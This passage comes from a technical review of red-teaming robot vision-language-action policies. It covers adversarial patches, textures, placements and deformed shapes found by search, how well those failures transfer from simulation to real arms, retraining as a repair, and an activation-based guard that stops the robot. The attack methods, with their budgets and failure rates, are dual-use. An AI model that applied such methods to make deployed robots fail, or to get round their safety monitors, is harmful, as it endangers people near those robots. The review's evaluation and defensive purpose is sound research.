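Here ε_k is the random change in variation k, L_k is the distance between the resulting action and the chosen one, b is a reference level such as the average distance, and c depends on the current noise level. The latent then moves a small step in the direction opposite to g.

In an example with one number of the latent, two variations and c = 1, raising the number by 1 gives a distance of 0.7, and lowering it by 1 gives 0.3. With b = 0.5, g is (0.2 · 1 + (−0.2) · (−1))/2 = 0.2, so the update lowers the number, which is the direction that gave the smaller distance.

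The default budget is 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or 204,800 per patch. Each query only requires the policy to compute an action for a stored image, without running a robot or simulator. Running OpenVLA for 1,000 rollouts of 200 steps takes about as many queries.

| Policy | No patch | Ordinary picture | Queries, pixel by pixel | Queries, with the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 42.3% | 86.0% |
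| π0-FAST | 14.5% | 20.8% | 31.3% | 100% |

On LIBERO, a search over the patch's individual pixels raised OpenVLA's failure rate little more than leaving an ordinary picture in place. The same number of queries worked when the generator had narrowed the search to a smaller set of plausible pictures. Han and colleagues also made patches by querying a version of OpenVLA trained on real robot images, and these still caused failure in 79.3% of rollouts on the LIBERO versions of the model.

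In a test of a printed patch, a real Franka arm was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, continued when someone removed it, and stopped again when it returned. Because everything else stayed the same, this is convincing evidence that the patch caused the arm to stop in that trial. However, this was a single demonstration, with no failure rate reported and no ordinary picture tested for comparison.

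DMT-Attack uses queries to find textures for cloths rather than solid objects. It needs no gradients, but it uses the policy's attention maps to guide the early part of the search, so it needs access to more than the policy's actions. When Xia and colleagues replaced their trained proposal network with two simpler evolutionary searches, the failure rate at the same budget was 32% to 34%, compared with 58% for their own method and 20% for random natural textures.

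*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches over the texture of a solid distractor using only queries to the policy. The distractor is a sphere, 3 cm in radius, placed at random on the table of a simulated two-armed robot. Its texture has 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers. The search method, SPSA, changes every number by a small random amount, up or down, and runs the policy, then runs it again with all the changes reversed. If the first run went worse for the robot, the whole texture moves a little in the first direction, and otherwise in the second. The score for each run combines task failure, distance from the normal path and jerkiness of movement.

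Running the policy twice per step takes little compute, but each pair of runs gives only one piece of information about 49,152 numbers. If the ideal direction stayed constant and the runs had no noise, 500 steps would produce a texture change whose cosine with that direction is only about √(500/49,152) ≈ 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match. Yang and colleagues took 500 steps for each of the 26 combinations of two policies (π0 and RDT) and 13 tasks. Even if all 13,000 steps shared the same ideal direction, the cosine would stay below 0.5. The optimization took about a week on one graphics processor.

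The sphere nevertheless lowered average success by 31% to 40%. Yang and colleagues credit the texture, but they measure the drop against scenes with no sphere. An added object can also block the arm or confuse the policy whatever its color, as the studies of random clutter found. Because SPSA provides so little information about so many texture values, the sphere's presence could account for much of the drop. Testing a gray sphere and a randomly colored one in the same positions would separate the two effects. Searching over 50 vertex colors, or over the latent of an image generator, would also be much more likely to find a texture that lowers success in the same number of runs.

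## What a failure found by search says about a deployed robot

The table compares the main studies covered so far and adds *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which searches for changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail. RoboMD is not in the table because its agent never runs the policy in the scenes it picks.

| Study | What varies | Access to the policy | Search budget | Random baseline | Feasibility | Real-robot test |
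|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distracted Robot* | Number, identity and position of distractors | Black-box | No search (6,000 random scenes) | The whole study | Spacing and visibility rules | π0 in 216 scenes |
| *LIBERO-VPro* | Identity and position of one distractor, set by rule | Black-box | No search | Lookalikes placed elsewhere | Unclear | 20 trials per policy and condition |
| Liu and colleagues (Eva-VLA) | Position of a flat picture; separately, object rotation or light | Black-box | Up to 500 settings | Average over random settings | Nearly certain for the picture, doubtful for rotations | Yes, but no failure rate for undisturbed scenes |
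| Zhang and colleagues (RedVLA) | Horizontal position of one object | Black-box | Up to 10 iterations | Random starting positions | People checked for a free path before the search | Objects placed by hand, 10 trials per task |
| Kanwal and colleagues (FATE-VLA) | Identity, position and orientation of the target | Black-box | 200 tests | Same number of random tests | Limits on position | No |
| Majumdar and colleagues (RoboART) | Twelve chosen changes | The policy's internal embedding | No search (100 edited images per change) | No | Unclear | More than 500 trials |
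| Lee and colleagues (*Beyond the Patch*) | Texture of a distractor | White-box | Gradient steps | Texture optimized for another goal | Policy could normally reach the target from each start | 30 trials per object and setup |
| Chen and colleagues (Tex3D) | Texture of the handled object | White-box | Gradient steps | Random noise | Plain repainting did little harm | 100 trials per task |
| Goel and colleagues | Shape of the handled object | Black-box | 100 shapes, each with 64 to 4,096 attempts | Worst of the random shapes (grasping only) | Parts of the shape stay fixed | 20 or 40 trials per shape |

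Most of these searches change one or two properties of a single object. They can't find a failure that depends on a combination, such as a can with a certain label in a certain spot.

The failure rates in these studies can't be ranked against each other. For π0.5, Eva-VLA reports that 46% of tasks failed and Tex3D reports 69%. RedVLA reports 95.5%, but that figure counts safety violations in any of up to ten attempts.

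The search budgets aren't comparable either. Goel and colleagues tried only 100 shapes per search, but for plug insertion they tested each one 128 times, for a total of 12,800 attempts. That is about 25 times the number of settings Eva-VLA's optimizer tries.

The random baselines also differ in how hard they are to beat. Eva-VLA compared its optimized positions with the average random position, while Goel and colleagues compared their optimized shapes with the worst of the random shapes they tried. The worst random shapes cut grasping success by 65%, and the optimized ones cut it by 76%. Most of the drop came from trying many shapes and keeping the worst, which a comparison with the random average would have hidden.

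### Four premises

Suppose a search reports a scene in which a policy usually fails. To conclude that a robot will fail in use because of a fault in its policy, we need four premises:

1. The failure repeats when the policy tries the scene again.
2. The scene is feasible.
3. The scene, or one close enough to it, occurs where the robot works.
4. The deployed robot shares the weakness, even though it works outside the simulator and may run a different policy.

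If only the second premise is false, the robot may still fail, but so would any other robot.

### Scenes that fail by chance

A search that tries many scenes will pick out some that were merely unlucky. Suppose there are 500 scenes, all with a true failure rate of 20%, and the policy tries each one ten times. The chance that a given scene produces at least six failures is

Σ C(10, k) · 0.2^k · 0.8^(10−k) ≈ 0.64%, summed over k = 6 to 10.

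About three of the 500 scenes will therefore show at least six failures by chance (500 × 0.0064 ≈ 3.2), and there is a 96% chance of at least one such scene. A tester who reports the worst scenes would list several with measured failure rates of 60% or more, although all 500 are equally hard.

Suppose one more scene has a true failure rate of 60%. It has a 63% chance of failing six or more times, in which case it will appear on the list beside about three ordinary scenes. The first ten rollouts of each scene aren't enough to identify the bad one, but 50 new rollouts of each would be. The bad scene should fail about 30 times and each ordinary one about 10 times, with chance typically shifting these counts by only three or so. Retesting all four scenes would take 200 rollouts, 4% of the 5,000 already used.

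The estimate should use only the new rollouts. The scene was chosen because of its results in the original ten, so pooling those with the new ones would give an ordinary scene an estimated failure rate of about 27%.

Running each candidate many times during the search also reduces the overestimate of the worst candidate's failure rate. If every plug shape that Goel and colleagues tried had a true failure rate of 20%, the worst of 100 shapes would appear to fail only about 29% of the time.

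Their grasping results are less secure. They used 64 attempts per shape, included any object that the robot originally grasped at least 25% of the time, and reported the largest relative drop in success across all the shapes tried. For an object with a 25% success rate, the worst of 100 equally graspable shapes would have a measured success rate of about 11% by chance. They would count that drop of more than half as catastrophic. The problem is much smaller for objects that the robot originally grasped reliably.

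### Feasibility and very high failure rates

A scene where the policy always fails is the most suspect, because the task may be impossible there, as it may be with some of Eva-VLA's rotated objects.

A single success by the policy is the easiest way to show that the task is possible in a scene. If the policy never succeeds there, another policy or a person steering the arm has to complete the task to show that it can be done.

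### How often a robot meets a bad scene

Suppose bad layouts make up 0.1% of the layouts a robot encounters, and each task starts from a new, independent layout. The chance of meeting at least one bad layout in 1,000 is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%.

A robot won't necessarily fail when it encounters a bad layout. π0.5 failed in 46% of its attempts with optimized pictures. If a robot fails at that rate in bad layouts, and one task in 1,000 has such a layout, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 tasks is about 37%.

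Small failure rates add up quickly when a robot works all day. Holiday Robotics, which built the factory simulator *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), calculates that a robot with a 95% success rate per job will complete 20 jobs in a row only 36% of the time. With a 99% success rate, that rises to 82%. Both figures assume that the jobs are independent, which the company notes may not be true if the scene carries over from one job to the next.

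This matters for clutter because a soda can may stay in the same spot for days. Suppose each layout lasts for 100 tasks. The robot then encounters only ten layouts in 1,000 tasks, and the chance that any of them is bad falls from 63% to 1%. But if one is bad, the robot will fail in about 46 of its 100 tasks. The expected number of these failures is 0.46 per 1,000 tasks whether or not layouts last. When they do last, the failures fall on about one owner in a hundred, whose robot will seem broken.

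None of the searches in the table measures how often bad scenes occur in real homes or workplaces. The widening test in Eva-VLA limits how much of the tabletop can be bad, but doesn't measure how often objects lie in the bad areas. To find out, a tester could photograph the places where robots will work and count the layouts that resemble the bad ones. This would take many photographs, because even if none of 3,000 independent layouts were bad, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true share is below 0.1%.

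### Accidents and deliberate placement

When clutter is accidental, a bad scene matters in proportion to how often it occurs. Someone who deliberately places an object to make the robot fail may need only one bad scene, because they can set it up whenever they like and try again if it doesn't work. If a placement causes failure in 46% of attempts, the chance of at least one failure in three independent attempts is 84%.

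The placement studies are relevant to both accidents and attacks, since someone may well leave a bottle in the arm's path without meaning any harm. Most of the texture studies are relevant mainly to attacks, because a pattern computed from OpenVLA's gradients won't appear on a tablecloth by accident.

Even if a bad scene exists, an attacker still has to find it and reproduce it accurately enough on a real table. They also need a reason to go to that trouble, since anyone standing next to a robot can stop it by putting a box over the cup. An optimized texture is more useful to someone who wants to avoid notice, leave before the failure happens, or make the robot do something specific.

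### Average-case and worst-case testing

Average-case testing estimates how often a robot will fail for its users, if the test scenes resemble theirs. Suppose a robot fails in 4% of ordinary layouts and 46% of bad ones, and bad layouts make up 0.1% of the total. In 1,000 tasks, it will fail about 40 times in ordinary layouts and 0.46 times in bad ones. Eliminating the failures in bad layouts would hardly change the total.

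The main argument for worst-case testing is that some failures do more harm than others. In this example, failures in the bad layouts do as much total harm as failures in the ordinary ones if each does about 87 times as much harm (40/0.46). This is plausible if ordinary failures are dropped carrots and the rare ones involve a pan of hot oil.

Random testing is also a slow way to find rare problems. A tester would need about 3,000 random layouts for a 95% chance of including at least one of these bad ones, and a single failure on it would look like any other failure. A search might find the problem within a few hundred rollouts and could then rerun the scene to show that the failure repeats.

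Another argument for worst-case testing is that the tester can choose which scenes to consider without estimating how often each one occurs. Those frequencies are usually the hardest thing to know, and they vary between kitchens.

For now, average-case tests are probably more informative than searches for most policies in clutter. CogACT and π0 failed in more than half of the randomly cluttered scenes in *Distracted Robot*, which is enough to show that they aren't ready for a messy kitchen. Searches will become more useful as average performance improves and failures become rarer.

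### Changing an object's shape

The fourth premise is partly about differences between policies. Most of the policies in these studies are copies fine-tuned on LIBERO, which a company would be unlikely to deploy. RedVLA's scenes worked about as well on other policies trained on the same demonstrations, but textures optimized on OpenVLA were much less effective against π0.5. A policy trained on different data could easily fail in different scenes.

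The premise is also about the difference between simulation and reality. Goel and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this, although their search varies the shape of the object the robot handles, not placement or texture.

A person or a vision-language model picks a few "handle" points on the object's surface that can move, while "anchor" points elsewhere stay fixed. When a handle moves, the surface around it bends smoothly. The search then runs for ten rounds:

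1. The program randomly moves half of the handles on each of ten candidate shapes.
2. The simulated robot attempts the task many times with each shape.
3. The program keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and copies them to fill the next round.

One search takes half an hour to four hours on a single graphics processor. For the USB plug, anchor points preserve the shape of the connector head, the end that enters the socket.

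The search can find failures without large distortions. It cut grasping success by 58% with a limit on how far the handles could move on average, and by 76% without the limit.

Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed four of the shapes and tested them on real arms.

| Task | Trials per shape | Success, original shape | Success, found shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug, first shape | 40 | 90% | 22.5% |
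| Inserting a USB plug, second shape | 40 | 90% | 55% |
| Grasping a mustard bottle | 20 | 80% | 30% |
| Grasping a screwdriver | 20 | 90% | 35% |

These drops are too large to be chance, and the trials with the original shapes show that the real robot wasn't simply bad at the task. Many of the other real-robot tests in the table lack such a control. The robot succeeded at least sometimes with every printed shape, so all four tasks were feasible.

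The two plug shapes had success rates of 25% and 45% in simulation, close to the 22.5% and 55% on the real arm. Each real rate comes from 40 trials and is uncertain by about 13 to 15 percentage points, so both differences are within the uncertainty.

This is a favorable case for transfer, however, because neither system takes ordinary camera images as input. The plug policy receives the arm's joint positions and the socket's location, and the grasping system receives a 3D point cloud from a depth camera, so unrealistic colors and lighting in the simulator could hardly affect them. A VLA model does take camera images, so a search on one also has to cope with the difference between simulated and real images. Goel and colleagues caution that transfer may not hold for all tasks and objects.

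Their real-robot tests also left out randomly deformed shapes, so the results show that the found shapes are harder than the originals, but not that they are harder than other slightly deformed plugs. Since manufacturers don't make plugs in these shapes, the third premise is still unresolved.

### Simulated and real success rates

Policies often rank in the same order in simulation as on real robots. Guru and colleagues compared five policies in cluttered scenes, using 1,000 simulated episodes per policy and 295 real episodes in total. The ranking was the same in both, and simulated and real success had a correlation of 0.79. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs a real scene in simulation, reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, but for only three policies.

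A correlation of 0.79 from only five policies is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. The ranking is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the simulator measures success accurately.

Agreement with real results also varies from one simulator to another. Success in SIMPLER closely tracked real success in its designers' own tests. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) found that SIMPLER's correlation with real results was 0.89 in one comparison but −0.27 in another, where the paper's own simulator reached 0.85.

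The average also doesn't show how results differ between kinds of change. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five VLA models on matching tasks in three simulators and on a real robot, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. "Layout" below means a different arrangement of the scene. "Vision" means blur, contrast and lighting, so these results don't directly cover object textures.

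| Simulator | Correlation with real success, layout | Correlation with real success, vision |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| SIMPLER | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| REALM | 0.87 | 0.67 |

With only five policies, these correlations are uncertain too. The same experiment compared how much each kind of change hurt the policies. On the real robot, visual changes were nearly always the least harmful, with an average score of 0.008 on a scale from 0 (least harmful) to 1 (most harmful). In SIMPLER they scored 0.54, so a tester who relied on it would have worried too much about appearance.

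Simulated success rates can be too high or too low. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy's success rate was 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation than on the real robot. In DREAM, simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real ones.

The main question about a failure found by search is whether a scene that fails in simulation also fails in reality. SO-101 Bench offers some evidence because it pairs simulated episodes with real ones. Simulated and real outcomes agreed in 56% to 91% of pairs, depending on the policy. In 57 pairs the policy failed only on the real robot, and in 10 it failed only in simulation, so missed failures were much more common than false alarms.

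The simulation missed failures partly because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily pushed it out of place. The policy GR00T N1.7 put an object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes but only 3 of 9 real ones. Searching over object placements would not reveal such a problem if the simulator has the bin's weight wrong.

Sometimes a policy fails a whole task in simulation but succeeds at it on the real robot. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), π0 never closed or grasped a box in any of four simulated versions. On the real robot, it closed the box in 60% of trials and grasped it in 100%. Each task had only five trials, but five successes out of five are hard to reconcile with a true success rate near zero.

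A robot can also succeed in both simulation and reality while moving differently in each. *X2Real* (2026) describes a task that a policy completed in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but in different ways. Even with similar success rates, a bottle placed in the simulated arm's path might not be in the real arm's path. This is a particular concern for searches that rely on the simulated path, like RedVLA's.

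Even when a simulator is accurate, most of the failures a search finds in it can be false alarms. Suppose the real robot would fail in 100 of 10,000 layouts, and the simulator shows failure in 90% of those and 2% of the rest. The simulator classifies about 98% of all layouts correctly. But a search that found every simulated failure would return 90 real problems and 198 false ones, so fewer than a third of its findings would be real.

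Rebuilding the found scenes on a real table would measure this directly. Goel and colleagues did so for four shapes, and Lee and colleagues did something similar with printed textures. For placements, a tester could rebuild 30 found scenes and 30 random ones, run the policy five times in each, and compare the failure rates. That takes 300 real trials, about as many as Guru and colleagues used.

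## Whether training on the found scenes repairs the policy

When a found scene also makes the real robot fail, the obvious next step is to train the policy on it. Training should improve the policy in the found scenes without making it worse in ordinary ones. It should also make failures harder to find in a new search on the repaired policy.

An imitation-trained policy learns from examples of the correct movement, so recordings of its failures aren't enough to retrain it. If the only change is a picture on the table, the correct movement stays the same, so engineers could replay old demonstrations with the picture in view. If an obstacle blocks the arm's path, someone has to record new demonstrations. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations but usually takes many attempts in a simulator.

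### Retraining on found scenes and shapes

Liu and colleagues retrained π0.5 on scenes that Eva-VLA's optimizer had found. Goel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to retrain their plug-insertion policies on the original plug and the deformed plugs that their search had found. The table gives failure rates in simulation before and after retraining.

| Study | Retrained on | Failure in found cases | Failure in normal conditions |
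|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Positions of a picture | 45.5% → 24.3% | 4% → 5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Light | 12.3% → 6.3% | 4% → 5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Object rotations | 85.8% → 56.8% | 4% → 5% |
| Goel and colleagues | First plug shape | 75% → 12.2% | 4% → 12.5% |
| Goel and colleagues | Second plug shape | 55% → 6.2% | 4% → 4% |
| Goel and colleagues | Five plug shapes, point-cloud policy | 68.7% → 18.7% | 14% → 12.7% |

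Liu and colleagues give a single average for normal conditions, which the table repeats. If that average comes from 2,000 rollouts, as in their main tests, a one-percentage-point rise could easily be chance.

They call the failure rates in found cases "worst-case" rates, and the "before" figures come from the original search. In describing the results, they don't say whether they reran the optimizer on the retrained policy. If they did, the worst positions it found for the picture are now about half as harmful. If they reused the old positions, π0.5 still fails in 24.3% of rollouts in the kind of scene it was retrained on, about twice its 12% failure rate at random positions before retraining.

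Rotation remains the biggest problem after retraining, perhaps because some of the rotated objects make the task impossible. Success with rotated objects rose from 14% to 43%. If the test reused the old orientations, at least 43% of those rollouts had a feasible scene, and a good part of what the search found was a real weakness in the policy.

Goel and colleagues report larger gains, but training on the first deformed plug lowered the policy's success with the original plug from 96% to 87.5% in simulation. They describe normal performance as preserved, but with 128 attempts per figure, a drop of 8.5 points is unlikely to be chance. This policy doesn't see the plug, so it has to use similar movements for every plug, and movements that suit a deformed plug may suit the original slightly less.

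The repairs also worked on the real arm without further training there. In 40 trials each, success rose from 22.5% to 90% with the first shape and from 55% to 82.5% with the second. With the original plug, the two repaired policies succeeded in 85% and 95% of trials, each only two trials away from the earlier 90%. This is strong evidence that a repair made in simulation can carry over to a real robot, although unrealistic camera images aren't a problem for these policies.

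Goel and colleagues tested each of these two policies only on the original plug and the deformed plug it had trained on. If they had also tested the first policy on the second deformed plug, they could have seen whether it had learned to handle deformed plugs in general or only the one it had trained on.

### Is the search worth it for training?

Training on almost any additional data may improve a policy, so the gains above don't show that the data had to come from a search. Sagar and colleagues came closer to testing this when they compared fine-tuning a cube-lifting policy on the failures RoboMD had ranked as most likely with fine-tuning it on other sets of failures. They tested the resulting policies on RoboMD's 21 variations in color, size and lighting, and reported "accuracy", which appears to be the average success rate over the variations.

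| Failures used for fine-tuning | Amount of data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.9% |
| Chosen by RoboMD | 1.29 GB | 92.8% |
| Three others | 1.29 GB | 75.4% |
| Five others | 2.15 GB | 81.3% |
| Six others | 2.58 GB | 64.8% |
| All | 9.00 GB | 85.5% |

Each failure accounts for 0.43 GB of data, so RoboMD's selection holds about three variations' worth and the full set about 21. Raising three variations from 0% to 100% success would have increased the average by 3/21, or about 14 percentage points, but the average rose by 25. If the selection did cover only three variations, the training must have improved success on others too.

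The comparison is hard to trust because adding a sixth failure to the training data lowered the score by more than 16 points, to below where it started. Either some of the data hurts the policy, or the score varies a lot from one training run to the next. Training on RoboMD's failures beat training on three other failures by 17 points, about the same size as this unexplained drop. Repeating each training run several times would show whether the lead is larger than the variation between runs.

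Majumdar and colleagues tested a repair on a real robot. RoboART had predicted that blue light, a blue table and a different table height would hurt their hybrid policy most. They collected about 100 demonstrations in each of these conditions, roughly an hour's worth, and continued training the policy on a mixture of 80% old data and 20% new. The success rate rose by a factor of two to seven in these three conditions, and by a factor of two to five under other colors of light and table, which were not in the new data. It also improved in normal conditions.

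The improvement in other colors suggests that what the policy learned was not specific to blue. But the experiment has no control with 300 new demonstrations from normal or randomly chosen conditions, so it's unclear how much RoboART's choice of conditions mattered. The retraining test also left out the distractors, so it doesn't show whether retraining works for clutter.

Rasouli and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA model on real-robot data with distractors, without searching for scenes that make the policy fail. They conclude that this is effective but doesn't remedy all the effects of clutter equally. Training on obstacles placed by a simple rule can also work very well, at least in simulation, as it did for π0.5 with blocked paths in LIBERO-Pro2.0.

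Searching for training scenes is probably more worthwhile when failures are rare. π0 fails in more than half of randomly cluttered scenes, so a few hundred random scenes contain plenty of failures. If only one layout in 1,000 causes a failure, 300 demonstrations in random layouts will most likely include none of the bad ones, and a search may be the only practical way to find them. A fair test would train one copy of a policy on found scenes and another on the same number of random scenes, then compare the two copies in both kinds of scene.

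### A guard that stops the robot

In RedVLA, Zhang and colleagues left the policy unchanged and added SimpleVLA-Guard, a small network that monitors π0's internal activity and stops the robot when a safety violation seems likely. They had noticed that this activity differed between safe and unsafe rollouts.

At each step, the guard reads 1,024 numbers from the part of π0 that generates movements. It keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues collected 400 safe and 400 unsafe rollouts across ten tasks. They set aside two of the tasks for testing and trained the guard on 70% of the rollouts from the other eight. Half of the safe rollouts contained a hazard, such as a knife, that the robot had avoided, so the guard couldn't do well just by recognizing hazards.

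There is also a safeguard against judging a rollout by its opening image. Step t of an unsafe rollout with T steps gets the training weight

w_t = t/(T − 1), for t = 0 to T − 1.

The weight is 0 at the first step, about 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. The guard is therefore penalized little for missing the danger at the start, and it has to learn from how the movement develops.

The stopping threshold also changes during the rollout. Zhang and colleagues divided each safe rollout into 100 stages and set a threshold for each stage that about 95% of safe rollouts stay below. The robot stops when the average of the last three scores exceeds the threshold.

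| | Tasks used in training | Two tasks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outcomes without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Unsafe outcomes with the guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success in normal scenes | 4.1 points | 10 points |

The paper's abstract describes the improvement as a reduction of up to 59.5%, but that figure is in percentage points (90.9 − 31.4). The relative reduction is about 65%. For tasks left out of training, the relative reduction is about 52%, and performance under normal conditions drops more than twice as much as it does for the trained tasks.

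The violation rates without the guard are also higher than the earlier transfer test would suggest. In that test, π0 committed the violation in only 57.8% of single trials in scenes refined on π0. The guard's test may have used scenes that cause violations more reliably, or counted several attempts instead of one. The guard might do better or worse in a typical found scene.

Stopping prevents harm but leaves the task unfinished, so the guard's usefulness depends on how often hazards occur. If one task in 1,000 contains such a hazard, then over 1,000 tasks the guard prevents about 0.6 violations on average and causes about 41 ordinary tasks to fail, or nearly 70 failed tasks for each violation prevented. That many failures is acceptable if the robot might otherwise swing a knife near a person, but not if it might only bump a milk carton. The filter that Park and colleagues added to π0.5 avoids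 much of this failure by steering the arm around the obstacle.

### Training against patches that draw attention

In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), Zhang, Yin and colleagues, a different team from RedVLA's, tried to repair a policy's vision directly. They first optimized flat, printable patches that draw the attention of the parts of OpenVLA that produce actions, then fine-tuned the model to keep its attention on the task.

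The training uses two copies of the model. The "teacher" sees a clean image, and the "student" sees a disturbed version of it. Only the student's image encoder changes, so the repaired policy runs as fast as before. The training minimizes

L = 0.5 · L_features + 1.0 · L_attention + 0.3 · L_geometry.

L_features measures how differently the two copies represent each region of the image. L_attention, which has the largest weight, measures how differently they distribute their attention when choosing an action. L_geometry compares how pairs of regions relate to each other and weights each pair by (m_i · m_j)², where m is how much attention the instruction's words draw to a region. Two regions with m values of 0.9 and 0.8, perhaps both on the target, get a weight of 0.52. If the second value is 0.1, as it might be for a patch of bare table, the weight is 0.008. The student therefore has to preserve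 the target's appearance much more closely than the background's.

With the optimized patches, the original OpenVLA failed in every LIBERO rollout. The repaired version failed in 28.6% on average, ranging from 14.2% to 56.8% across suites, and the paper reports that the repair preserved performance on clean images. Other studies put OpenVLA's normal failure rate on LIBERO at about 24%, so little of the patches' effect seems to remain on average. On a real arm with printed patches, the repair raised the success rate from 23% to 65%, with 100 trials per condition.

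These tests didn't include distractors or object textures. The simulated patches covered 5% of the camera image and could appear anywhere in it. The real ones were flat squares between 5 and 20 cm wide. A texture wrapped around the target, as in Tex3D, could be harder to defend against, because a policy can't ignore the object it has to pick up.

The paper's overview describes the repaired policy as succeeding "under the same patch", which suggests that the patch was optimized before the repair. Someone with access to the repaired model's weights could optimize a new patch against it. Zhang and colleagues warn that some other kinds of defense can create a false sense of security unless people test them against attacks adapted to the defense, and this warning also applies to fine-tuning.

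### Searching again after the repair

A policy can improve greatly in the found scenes while its worst case hardly changes. Suppose a search finds four cells on a table where the policy fails 90% of the time but misses a fifth cell where it fails 85% of the time. Training fixes the four cells, but the worst-case failure rate falls only from 90% to 85%.

Training can also create a new weakness. The policy uses the same network weights in every scene, so correcting its movement in one scene can change its movement in others. It may also learn a new shortcut. If a soda can stands on the left in all the new demonstrations and the arm always swings right, the policy may learn to swing right whenever it sees the can. It will then hit the can when someone puts it on the right.

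In the earlier example with 100 cells, retraining might lower the failure rate from 90% to 10% in the four bad cells but raise it from 10% to 90% in four others. The average-case rate would still be 13.2% and the worst case 90%, but a test on only the old scenes would make the repair look successful.

A new search could reveal either problem. Running both versions of the policy in the newly found scenes, with fresh rollouts, would then show which one it is:

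| Repaired policy in the new scenes | Original policy in the new scenes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails often | Fails often | The first search missed this weakness |
| Fails often | Fails rarely | Training created the weakness |
| Fails rarely | Either | The repair withstood this search |

For π0.5 and the picture on the table, the new search should test at least 500 settings per task, as the original did, and start from several different positions. If π0.5 then failed only about 12% of the time at the worst positions found, no more than it did at random positions before the training, that would be good evidence that the weakness had not simply moved to other positions. If it failed 46% of the time again, the training probably fixed only the positions it covered.

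Even a good test result after training could be misleading, because a partial repair makes the remaining failure regions smaller and harder to find. If training shrinks the share of table positions where the policy fails from 2% to 0.2%, a test of 500 random positions will find one failure on average instead of ten, and will find none 37% of the time. Testing a repaired policy therefore requires a larger search than testing the original.

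The new search also has to target whatever protects the robot. For SimpleVLA-Guard, that means looking for scenes where the robot commits a violation before the guard stops it. Zhang and colleagues mention no such search when they describe the guard's online test in RedVLA.

If the new search finds scenes that make the policy fail, engineers can train on those and search again. They should keep the earlier scenes in the training data, because a new round of training can undo what the policy learned in the previous one. Sagar and colleagues found that fine-tuning on all the selected failures together worked better than fine-tuning on one subset after another.
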